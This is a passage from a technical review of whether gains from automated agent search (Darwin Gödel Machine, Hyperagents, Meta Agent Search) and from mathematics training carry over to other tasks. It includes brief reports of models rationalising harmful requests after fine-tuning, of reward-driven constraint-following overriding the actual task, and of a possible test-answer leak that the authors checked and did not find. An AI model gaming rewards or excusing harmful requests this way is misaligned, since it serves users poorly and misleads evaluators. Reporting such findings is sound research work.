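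Hu and colleagues did not equalise the cost per question. They call their comparison fair in the sense that all agents used the same programming framework. They report costs only for whole runs of search and evaluation, about $500 for ARC and $300 for each of the other benchmarks, and leave adding cost as a second objective to future work.

The hand-made agents offer a partial check on whether more calls alone raise the DROP score. Self-consistency scored 64.4 with five sampled answers, and a single chain of thought scored 64.2. Self-Refine, which can criticise and rewrite its answer up to five times, scored 59.2. The best of the seven, Role Assignment, uses two calls, one to choose an expert role and one to answer in it. So more calls don't automatically raise the score, and the found agents must at least have used theirs better.

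The lack of a gain on MMLU also doesn't show whether the gains on other tasks come from a transferable skill in checking or just from extra calls. Extra calls might fix slips in arithmetic and reading but not gaps in knowledge, which would produce the same pattern. Comparing the agents on DROP with a hand-made agent that samples more answers on an equal budget could separate the two explanations.

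### A second look at cost and benefit

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, repeated the searches on the same four benchmarks, again with GPT-4o designing agents for GPT-3.5. They ran each search three times and got weaker results than the original study. On DROP, the archive method averaged 71.9, compared with 79.4 in 2024. On MGSM, it averaged 41.2% and beat the best hand-made agent by 2.8 points, compared with the 14.4-point lead Hu and colleagues had found.

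The two studies used different test questions, so these scores aren't strictly comparable. But if a search on DROP usually reaches about 72, 79.4 is too high a standard, and the agents designed on mathematics kept most of the normal gain. The original mathematics search may also have been lucky, in which case a typical one would produce weaker agents to transfer.

El and colleagues also tested whether the archive helps. In one variant, the meta agent saw only the seven hand-made agents in every round, not its own earlier designs. The best agents from this variant averaged 55.9 over the four benchmarks, compared with 52.2 with the full archive. If the designs don't build on one another, the search amounts to asking GPT-4o for about 30 ideas and keeping those that do best on mathematics. Those ideas come from the model's general knowledge of agent design, so it would not be surprising if many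 of them also worked on other kinds of task.

The study's cost results support part of the rival explanation. The designed agents cost more per question on average than the hand-made ones, and the archive method produced the most expensive ones. El and colleagues calculated how many questions an agent would have to answer before its cost per correct answer, including the cost of the search, fell below that of the best hand-made agent. The variant without earlier designs broke even after about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU, but never on MGSM or GPQA. The archive method did not break even on any of the four. On DROP it scored about 11% higher than the best hand-made agent, so it must also have cost at least 11% more per question.

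However, this test does not hold budgets equal. Cost per correct answer favours cheap agents, because doubling an agent's budget rarely doubles its accuracy. An agent can therefore do worse on this measure and still reach scores that a hand-made agent could not reach on any budget. The study confirms that there was extra computation but does not show how much of the gain came from it.

### AutoRAS and the flat transfer table

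Some later papers report much better transfer results. *AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to assemble an agent for each question from ready-made blocks. The blocks, which run on GPT-4o-mini, include step-by-step reasoning, voting, writing and running Python code, and filters against malicious instructions. Training rewards the network for correct answers, low cost and resistance to attacks.

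Yue and colleagues trained the network separately on four datasets and tested each version on MMLU and MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. MSMARCO tests question answering and ProgramDev tests programming.

| Training set | Training tasks | Score on MMLU | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 40 | 83.0% | 56.4% |
| MATH | 119 | 83.7% | 57.4% |
| MSMARCO | 20 | 81.7% | 56.6% |
| ProgramDev | 6 | 83.0% | 56.8% |

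The choice of training set hardly matters. The largest differences are three questions out of 153 on the MMLU test and five out of 486 on the MATH test. Yue and colleagues conclude that the network has learned design principles that don't depend on the dataset.

The flat table could also mean that training contributed little on any of the four datasets, and that the blocks and GPT-4o-mini would have produced about the same scores without it. If an untrained network would score far below 83% on MMLU, the transfer is excellent, but if it would score about the same, there was no gain to transfer. We can't tell which is true because the table has no row for an untrained network. The ProgramDev row gives a strong reason to check, because training on six programming tasks led to the same MMLU score as training on 40 MMLU questions.

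The paper gives scores for simpler methods, but they can't replace the missing row for an untrained network. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 73.2% on MMLU and 46.3% on MATH, and combining six of its step-by-step answers raised these scores to 79.7% and 48.0%. Running code probably helps a lot on MATH. Neither of these methods can do it, but an untrained network could select the code block by chance and get some of the benefit.

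Other experiments suggest that training does matter. When Yue and colleagues kept the same blocks but trained the network with two other standard algorithms, it scored 79.1% and 78.4% on MMLU and about 53% on MATH, so the blocks alone don't guarantee the higher scores. They also replaced the component that detects failures with random guesses, and scores fell by only about two points on each benchmark. But the network was still trained with a reward for correct answers, so this was not an untrained baseline either.

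The missing row would be cheap to add, since running the trained network on the whole MMLU test cost about 33 cents. The tester would run the untrained network on both test sets, letting it choose blocks under the same rules about which sequences are valid.

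## A self-rewriting coding agent on a second coding benchmark: the Darwin Gödel Machine

In Meta Agent Search, GPT-4o designed every agent. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead built a coding agent that edits its own harness. They evolved it separately on two coding benchmarks, then tested the best agent from each on the other. Each transferred agent can therefore be compared with one tuned directly on the benchmark it is tested on.

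A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmark scores instead.

### How the agent rewrites itself

The search begins with a single, deliberately simple agent. It has a command line and a file editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the search program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, giving each agent the weight

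1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *a* is the agent's benchmark score and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has nine such children gets a weight of 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that solves 20%. Weak agents therefore stay in play, and some of them lead to better ones later.

OpenAI's o1 model then reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent had failed, and proposes one general improvement. The parent edits its own code to implement the proposal, producing a child. The search program scores the child and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The backbone model stays fixed during the search, so any gain comes from the harness.

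Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot. SWE-bench Verified contains real issues from Python projects, and a fix may involve several files. Polyglot has exercises in Python, C++, Rust, Go, Java and JavaScript. Most require writing a solution from scratch in one file. The SWE-bench search took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The researchers tested promising agents on 60 tasks and the best of them on 200, of which 153 come from Django, a web framework. For Polyglot, they used up to 60 tasks in the search, then ran the best agent on all 225 tasks in the benchmark.

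### The share of gain kept in each direction

The table gives the scores, with the number of solved tasks in brackets. The paper does not give these numbers for the two cross-benchmark runs, but 24.5% is consistent with 49 of 200 tasks and 28.9% with 65 of 225.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% (40) | 14.2% (32) |
| Evolved on SWE-bench | 50.0% (100) | 28.9% (65) |
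| Evolved on Polyglot | 24.5% (49) | 30.7% (69) |

From SWE-bench to Polyglot, the share of gain kept is

(28.9 − 14.2) / (30.7 − 14.2) = 14.7 / 16.5 ≈ 0.89

and from Polyglot to SWE-bench it is

(24.5 − 20.0) / (50.0 − 20.0) = 4.5 / 30.0 = 0.15

The SWE-bench agent did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that had evolved there, while the Polyglot agent gained little on SWE-bench.

The second figure may be slightly too low, because the 50.0% comes from the same tasks the search used to choose the winner. On Polyglot, the winner gained 24 points on its 50-task tuning set but only 16.5 on the full benchmark. If the SWE-bench gain shrank in the same proportion on fresh tasks, it would be about 21 points, and the share kept would rise to 22%.

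### Whether 4.5 points can be told from noise

The Polyglot agent's gain on SWE-bench amounts to nine tasks out of 200. Treating the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 200 + 0.245 × 0.755 / 200) ≈ 0.042

or 4.2 points. The gain is barely larger than its standard error, and the 95% interval runs from −3.6 to 12.6 points. Two equally good agents would differ by at least this much in more than a quarter of such comparisons.

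Both agents attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task could give a clearer answer. A net gain of nine tasks would be convincing if it came from nine new successes and no new failures, but not if it came from 29 new successes and 20 new failures. A sign test, which counts only the tasks where the two outcomes differ, would reach the usual 5% threshold only if the Polyglot agent failed no more than four of the 40 tasks that the starting agent had solved. That seems unlikely, because at the median rate of 13% that Liu and Han measured, a rerun alone would change 26 outcomes here.

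The SWE-bench agent clearly improved on Polyglot, solving 33 more of the 225 tasks, a gain of nearly four standard errors. Its 89% share of the Polyglot agent's gain is much less certain, because it finished only four tasks behind that agent. A rough 95% range for the share is 40% to 140%, compared with −10% to 40% for transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench. The two shares differ by about 2.6 standard errors, so the asymmetry is probably not just noise in the scoring. However, this calculation ignores chance variation in the search, and each transferred agent came from a single search.

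### The change of backbone model

The SWE-bench search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to attempt the tasks, and the Polyglot search used the cheaper o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues also tried each evolved harness with other models on the benchmark it was evolved on. Each cell below gives the starting agent's score, then the evolved agent's.

| Backbone model | SWE-bench agent on SWE-bench | Polyglot agent on Polyglot |
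|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% → 50.0% | 32.0% → 33.3% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% → 33.0% | 14.2% → 30.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% → 59.5% | 35.6% → 36.8% |

*Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents* concludes from both sets of results that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the Polyglot results do not, because the Polyglot harness gained only about three tasks out of 225 with either Claude model. The starting agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored higher than the evolved agent with o3-mini, so the Polyglot search may mostly have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini.

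This complicates the transfer result, because the paper does not name the model used in the cross-benchmark runs. The starting scores of 14.2% on Polyglot and 20.0% on SWE-bench suggest that the runs used o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, respectively. If the SWE-bench agent instead ran on Polyglot with Claude, its score of 28.9% would be 3.1 points below the starting agent's 32.0%. This is plausible because the printed code of the SWE-bench agent selects Claude, and running it with o3-mini would have required changing that line.

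Even if the models were the expected ones, each transfer run changed the model as well as the tasks. The Polyglot harness barely helped Claude on Polyglot, so its small gain on SWE-bench may be due more to the model than to the benchmark. Running the Polyglot agent on SWE-bench with o3-mini could help separate the two effects. The table already has the two scores needed for comparison, 23.0% for the starting agent and 33.0% for the SWE-bench agent.

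### General skill or shared conventions

Zhang and colleagues read the gains in both directions as "general skill acquisition rather than overfitting". One possible source of overfitting was that o1 had access to SWE-bench's private tests when it diagnosed failures on that benchmark, so its proposals might have passed answers on to the agent. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this. The gain on Polyglot is also good evidence against it, since memorised fixes for Django would not help with exercises in Rust. The 4.5-point gain on SWE-bench adds little evidence, because the true gain could be zero.

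The code changes look general. The SWE-bench agent gained the ability to view selected lines of a file, replace a single passage and summarise long conversations. It also rejects empty patches, writes up to three candidate solutions and uses the project's existing tests to choose among them. The Polyglot agent gained similar editing commands and makes up to three attempts, reading the test results after each. Most of these features are standard in coding agents. OpenHands, a human-designed agent, scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same model. The search therefore started from a weak agent and largely caught up with existing practice, and such gains should carry over to most programming work.

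The code may also explain the asymmetry. Tools for handling long files and long conversations do no harm on a short exercise. But the Polyglot agent runs fixed test commands for each language and counts the passes and failures in their output, which may work poorly in a large project that runs its tests differently.

Part of the gain may come from more attempts, since the starting agent makes one per task and the evolved agents can make three. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run, but they did not give the starting agent the same budget.

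Both benchmarks give the agent a code repository and a written task, then grade the edited files with hidden tests. A rule that rejects empty patches therefore helps on both, though it would be unhelpful if nothing needed fixing. Repairing a large project and writing a short program are different enough to expose rules that fit only one of them. But the tasks are still similar, so a good result is only weak evidence of how the agent would do on work that does not end in tested code.

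In a smaller experiment within Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues evolved an agent on the Python tasks alone and tested it on the other languages. It did somewhat worse there than the agent evolved on all the languages, but much better than the starting agent and Aider, an established coding agent. So its improvements were not all specific to Python. However, some exercises recur across languages, such as Wordy, which appears in Python, Java, JavaScript and Rust. The benchmark's other conventions also stay the same, so this test could not detect a shortcut that works across the whole benchmark.

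SWE-bench is public, so models may also have seen its tasks in training. Zhang and colleagues consider this likely, and less likely for the more obscure Polyglot. Memorised fixes would raise the scores of both the starting and the evolved agent, so much of the effect would cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. It would not cancel if the evolved harness made better use of half-remembered fixes, for instance by letting the model try three patches. In that case, part of the 30-point gain from direct tuning would come from better recall, and the 15% share would understate how much programming skill the Polyglot agent transferred to SWE-bench. The 89% share would be less affected, since the scores in that calculation all come from Polyglot.

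### Hyperagents and the ability to improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that both its tasks and its rewriting of itself involve coding. An agent that became better at reviewing papers would not necessarily become better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to tasks of this kind. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the tasks and a meta agent that rewrites the program. The meta agent can also rewrite itself, so the procedure for finding improvements, which was a fixed prompt in the original system, can change during the search.

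They evolved hyperagents on two jobs at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and writing reward functions, which are formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns. The robot had to walk forward in the tuning task and raise its torso as high as possible in the test, so even this part involved some transfer. Over five runs, the median test score rose from 0.06 to 0.37 for the robot and from 0 to 0.71 for paper review. The zero is misleading because the initial agent failed to give its answers in the required format. About half of the papers seem to have been accepted, so guessing would score around 0.5. An existing reviewing agent scored 0.63.

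Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the ability to improve agents carries over to another field, the grading of solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They froze a meta agent and let it produce up to 50 new task agents. Their measure is

imp@50 = test score of the best new task agent − test score of the initial task agent

where "best" means best on separate validation tasks. A meta agent that had learned something general about improving agents should achieve more in 50 rounds than an untrained one. The table gives medians over five runs.

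| Parts carried over from the earlier runs | imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |
| Both, from a Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to the earlier jobs | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

An ordinary transfer test would have missed this, because the hyperagents from the earlier runs scored zero at grading before the 50 rounds. The useful part was the meta agent, which had developed methods such as recording scores across rounds and noting which changes had worked.

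The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because fixing the output format could account for much of the 0.63. The initial task agent scored zero at grading because of its format, as it had in paper review. The untrained meta agent, whose only instruction was to modify any part of the code, usually failed to fix even the format in 50 rounds. The experiment shows that the experienced meta agents could reliably produce a working grader, but it did not measure how much they would improve one that already worked.

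In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues paired an experienced meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, an existing grading program, and let the system evolve for 200 rounds. The score rose from 0.67 to 0.70 on the 100 test tasks, a gain of three tasks, and from 0.56 to 0.60 on the full benchmark. They report no matching run with an untrained meta agent, so it is unknown how much the earlier experience helped.

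The advantage also seems to fade in longer searches. When hyperagents could rewrite themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 at grading and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience seems to have given them a head start but not a clearly better final result. A later section covers RecurSciBench, an independent test of the method.

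### The Mendel Gödel Machine

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) again tested the weaker direction of transfer between coding tasks, from Polyglot to repository work. The Darwin Gödel Machine works from one failed task at a time when it rewrites an agent. Their system gives the agent more evidence, because it can also compare an agent's behaviour on two tasks, or two agents' behaviour on the same task. They compared the system with HGM, an earlier successor of the Darwin Gödel Machine that learns from single failures.

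They evolved both on 60 Polyglot tasks with a Qwen model, then froze the harnesses and ran them on parts of SWE-bench Pro, which has harder repository tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers projects in several languages.

| Agent | Polyglot (source) | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 50.8% | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| HGM | 77.9% | 13.3% | 43.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 93.2% | 26.7% | 55.0% |

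HGM gained 27 points on its source tasks and almost nothing elsewhere. Its loss on SWE-bench Pro counts as negative transfer, but the percentages fit a test of 30 or 60 tasks, which would make the loss only one or two tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on the two target benchmarks. If both tests had 60 tasks, each gain is about 1.4 standard errors and their average is about two, which is moderate evidence that some of its improvement carried over. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few independent searches, so another search with the same method might give a different result. They also did not evolve an agent on either target benchmark, so the share of the gain kept is unknown.

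In a separate test, they evolved harnesses on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then ran them on the same tasks with different models. The new system's harness raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 50.0% to 66.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.0% to 75.0%, compared with 68.3% to 78.3% for the original Qwen model. The DeepSeek models may have gained more partly because the starting harness suited them poorly. Because the tasks were the same ones used in the search, a harness that had overfitted to them could still do well with a new model.

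## Language models trained on mathematics and tested on other work

Meta Agent Search and the Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the code around a backbone model, so deleting the new code would restore the original agent. Training instead changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and can overwrite skills unrelated to the training tasks. A trained model may therefore score badly on a target family either because it learned only narrow tricks or because training damaged skills it already had.

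*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training models on mathematics. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own solutions, and training makes the ones that reach the right answer more likely.

### The survey and its transferability index

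Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 downloadable models on twelve benchmarks, four in each of three groups. The first group covers competition and school mathematics. The second, "other reasoning", covers programming, graduate-level science, planning and healthcare exams. The third, "non-reasoning", covers answering questions about a passage (CoQA), following exact instructions (IFEval), recognising false statements (HaluEval) and common sense about time (MC-TACO).

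Their transferability index starts from the relative gain on each benchmark, which is the change in score divided by the starting version's score. Averaging this over a group gives Δ*R*, and then:

transferability index = (Δ*R* on the target group / Δ*R* on mathematics) × 100

Unlike the share of gain kept, this index divides by the gain on the source, so it needs no second training run.

OpenThinker2-32B, an SFT model built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, gives a typical value. Its score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 16.7 to 76.3, a relative gain of 3.569. With the other benchmarks included, the calculation for non-reasoning tasks is:

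mathematics: (3.569 + 2.455 + 0.178 + 0.429) / 4 ≈ 1.658

non-reasoning: (−0.553 − 0.418 − 0.425 − 0.231) / 4 ≈ −0.407

index: −0.407 / 1.658 × 100 ≈ −24.5

Its index for other reasoning was +16.0. Most models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL) improved on other reasoning. On non-reasoning tasks, all nine surveyed SFT models had a negative index, from −3.1 to −166.3, while five of the six RL models had a positive one.

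The index is unreliable when a starting score is close to zero. Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL has a non-reasoning index of +104.5, although its average score on those four benchmarks fell slightly. Its CoQA score rose from 0.3 to 1.3, which counts as a gain of 333%.

The survey also compares models with different starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models started from "Instruct" versions, which developers had already trained to follow instructions, while all six RL models started from base versions without that training. On IFEval, the SFT model OpenThinker2-7B fell from 80.0 to 47.7, and the RL model SimpleRL-7B rose from 47.4 to 48.4. They finished less than a point apart, but OpenThinker2-7B had started 32.6 points higher, so its score had more room to fall. The RL model with a negative index, DAPO-Qwen-32B, had an unusually high starting score on IFEval and fell from 83.8 to 59.8.

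### One base model trained in two ways

The controlled experiment removes this problem. Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, once with RL and twice with SFT. For SFT, they took solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B and kept only those with correct answers. Only one SFT run used solutions with a long "thinking" passage before each answer.

| Benchmarks | Starting version | SFT, with thinking | SFT, no thinking | RL |
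|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, average | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| of which programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| of which planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Non-reasoning, average | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |
| of which IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| of which HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The paper reports an average of 60.0 for the RL model on other reasoning tasks, but the four scores average 51.0. The RL model still scored highest in every group. It also improved at programming, while both SFT models got worse.

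The scores describe these results better than the transferability index does. The SFT model without thinking kept more of its non-reasoning ability than the one with thinking, yet its non-reasoning index is −250.2, compared with −41.2. The index divides by the gain in mathematics, and this model's gain was so small that the division inflated its loss. For other reasoning, the paper reports an index of 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for SFT with thinking, but recalculating from its benchmark scores gives 83.9 and 85.7. Nearly all of both recalculated figures comes from the planning benchmark, where the starting version scored only 10.7. Without that benchmark, the index is about 15 for RL and −1 for SFT with thinking.

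### Telling narrow learning from damage

If a model has learned only narrow tricks, its score on other kinds of task should stay about the same. The fall from 69.2 to 42.3 on IFEval therefore needs another explanation, such as lost skill or the form of the answers.

Huan and colleagues also tested the released Qwen3-14B, which can answer with or without a thinking passage. It scored 42.9 on IFEval with thinking and 90.5 without. On HaluEval it scored 5.5 with thinking and 70.7 without. The weights were the same both times, so a loss of skill cannot explain the lower scores. In one test prompt, the instruction was to repeat the request before writing anything else, and then write a resignation email. The SFT model broke this instruction by thinking aloud first, then repeated itself for thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

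But thinking aloud does not fully explain the poor IFEval results, because the SFT model trained without thinking did equally badly. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deleted the thinking passage before scoring IFEval and still found that the score dropped after one pass through the training data.

Another measurement is Pass@*N*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *N* attempts. A model that rarely uses a skill can still show it if the tester samples enough answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after RL on mathematics, Google's Gemma-3-12B did worse than before on a puzzle called BoxNet when given one attempt, but better when given 1,024. A tester who sampled only one answer would have concluded that training had damaged the skill.

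| Measurement | If the model learned only narrow tricks | If training damaged earlier skills |
|---|---|---|
| Score on tasks the starting version did well | About unchanged | Lower |
| Score on tasks the starting version could not do | No gain | Usually no gain, so this cannot separate the causes |
| Pass@*N* with many attempts | Close to the starting version | Lower if the skill is gone; close to the starting version if the model merely uses it less |
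| Scoring only the final answer, or turning thinking off | Little change | Little change; a recovery points to answer format instead |
| Scores at several points in training | Flat | A fall, which further training may reverse |

### Why the training methods might differ

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. RL adjusts solutions that the model already writes, so it can leave most other behavior unchanged. SFT pushes the model towards the teacher's wording throughout each solution, including habits that don't suit other tasks.

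They measured this movement with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the next token. On IFEval prompts, the divergence from the starting version was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the SFT model without thinking. In the email example, training changed the ranking of 14 of the RL model's tokens and 158 of the SFT model's, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively".

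Their measurements of the model's internal activations support this account less clearly. They summarised the activations in two dimensions and calculated how far the centre moved. On mathematics, it moved 8.5 units under RL and 19.2 under SFT with thinking. On non-reasoning tasks, where the scores differed most, the distances were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2.

Other experiments suggest that training on the model's own answers is what matters. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared four training objectives on science questions. The two that used the model's own answers reached the same accuracy as the two that used fixed data, but with less KL divergence from the starting model. One of the fixed-data methods also penalised wrong answers, but this was not enough to keep the model close to it.

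It is less certain how well KL divergence predicts lost skill. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an *R*² of 0.96 for the relationship in *RL's Razor*, but much of that paper's evidence came from synthetic tasks. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to an *R*² of about 0.27. KL divergence may be a useful warning, but it can't replace testing the skills themselves.

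Cheng and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism. A problem often has several valid solution strategies, and RL can reward all of them, while SFT reinforces only those the teacher demonstrated. Their mathematical model predicts that either method will harm performance on a target task if it suppresses every strategy that works there. In their samples, RL also narrowed the range of strategies, reducing the average number per question from 3.24 to 2.66.

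### The objection that SFT stopped too early

Ren and colleagues reproduced the weak transfer of SFT when they trained for one pass through about 20,000 mathematics solutions. When they continued to eight passes, scores on several other benchmarks fell at first, then rose above the starting model's. Huan and colleagues had stopped after 1.5 passes, so they may have tested their SFT models during the dip.

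The choice of training data also made a large difference. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base after eight passes:

| Training data | MATH500 | Programming | Graduate science | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting version) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Teacher's mathematics solutions, with thinking | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions, thinking removed | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
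| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| An arithmetic game, with thinking | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

In the arithmetic game, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The game contains little mathematical knowledge, but its solutions involve trying, checking and backtracking. Training on it raised the MATH500 score by 13.7 points, compared with 17.3 points for training on the mathematics solutions.

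Ren and colleagues also trained a copy on programming solutions with the same number of examples and the same schedule, which makes it possible to calculate the share of gain kept in both directions. From mathematics to programming it is

(55.1 − 37.5) / (66.9 − 37.5) = 17.6 / 29.4 ≈ 0.60

and from programming to mathematics, measured on AIME 2024, it is

(60.3 − 14.7) / (66.0 − 14.7) = 45.6 / 51.3 ≈ 0.89

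The exact shares are uncertain because the solutions came from different teachers and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but they are far too large to come from memorisation alone.

SFT did not transfer well in every setting. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or nothing even after long training, and InternLM2.5-20B still lost four points on IFEval. Training with thinking also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, which reasoning benchmarks would not show. A rule-based detector flagged 67.3% of Qwen3-14B's responses for rationalizing such requests, for example by calling them educational, up from 6.3% before training.

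Cheng and colleagues appear to support the original contrast between SFT and RL, since they reused Huan and colleagues' mathematics data and again found broader losses with SFT. However, they also trained for 1.5 passes over the data, so their result does not resolve the objection about stopping too early. They found that RL can cause losses too. With the same training data, Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on many non-mathematical tasks, and Qwen scored higher on graduate science after SFT than after RL.

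### The objection that RL had more data

Huan and colleagues matched the methods by the number of passes through the problems. But RL produced 16 answers each time it used a problem, or about 1.1 million in all:

140 steps × 512 problems × 16 answers = 1,146,880

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) processed about 70,000 solutions. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an imbalance between SFT and reinforcement learning (RL) matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve general reasoning tasks. SFT did worse than RL when it used one solution per problem, but roughly as well when it used about 138,000 solutions, the same number as RL. About 98,000 of these solutions ended in wrong answers, but including them helped, perhaps because many of the intermediate steps were sound.

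SFT on a mixture of solutions, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model, did better than RL. This weakens the claim that SFT can only memorise, but the method still depends on RL to produce most of its data. The result also fits the finding in *Retaining by Doing* that SFT on solutions produced by RL causes less forgetting.

Answer format may again explain part of the difference. On MMLU-Pro, a test whose questions mostly have ten choices, Hou and colleagues' starting version scored 9.2%, about what guessing would earn. RL raised this to 45.7%, while SFT on the larger model's solutions lowered it to 1.1%. A score so far below chance suggests that the scoring program often could not find an answer. If so, some of RL's apparent transfer came from putting answers in a form the program could read.

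Ren and colleagues compared SFT and RL using the same problems and number of weight updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, but results for general abilities were mixed. They did not match total computing, and they warn that RL depends heavily on the design of its reward. Which method does better can depend on whether the problems, solutions, updates or computing are matched, so a comparison has to state which were.

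Transfer scores are also harder to interpret when a model learns from a teacher model. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes solutions and the teacher gives feedback on them. Training on programming or science questions generally improved performance in mathematics too, and changing the teacher affected transfer more than changing the subject. A model trained on mathematics this way may therefore pick up other skills from its teacher, so its scores on other tasks don't measure only the effect of the mathematics training.

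### IFBench: new instructions of the same kind

IFEval uses 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, which has 58 new types. Both benchmarks test whether a model follows exact instructions, so moving from IFEval to IFBench is a smaller change than moving from mathematics to programming.

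Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval in 2025, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues interpret the gap as strong overfitting, but they deliberately chose difficult instructions for IFBench, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, so even a model with no overfitting would score lower on it. Comparing gains avoids this problem. The open model Tülu 3 8B gained 9.6 points on IFEval and 8.2 on IFBench between its SFT stage and its finished version, which suggests that much of its improvement was not specific to IFEval's list of instructions.

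Their training experiments give better evidence of narrow learning. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did worse than a model trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range alone, and often better. They also wrote 29 new types of instruction for training, none of which appear in IFBench. RL on these and IFEval's types raised an earlier Tülu model's score from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench.

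This training also damaged other abilities. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by one to two points. The reward checked only whether an answer obeyed the constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues found that models trained this way tended to put the constraint ahead of the task, for instance when asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. They suggest adding a second reward for answer quality.

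## Game-playing harnesses on unseen games: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the set of puzzle games Rodionov used to develop his stopping instruction. Its makers argue that a harness built on a few of the games does not help on others, and they cite a test they ran before the launch. They published two results from that test, and one of them is evidence against their claim.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, with at most seven kinds of action, such as moving up or clicking on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out how to play and what counts as winning. Every game has at least six levels, and the first is deliberately easy. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

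The score compares the agent's actions with those of people. If a level takes people *h* actions and the agent *a* actions, the agent receives

min{(*h* / *a*)², 1.15}

and a level it does not complete scores zero. An agent that needs 100 actions where people need 10 therefore gets 1%. Later levels count for more in the average, and no game can score above 100%.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are harder and deliberately unlike the public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, called the semi-private set, and keeps the other 55 for a competition.

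### Two kinds of overfitting and two leaderboards

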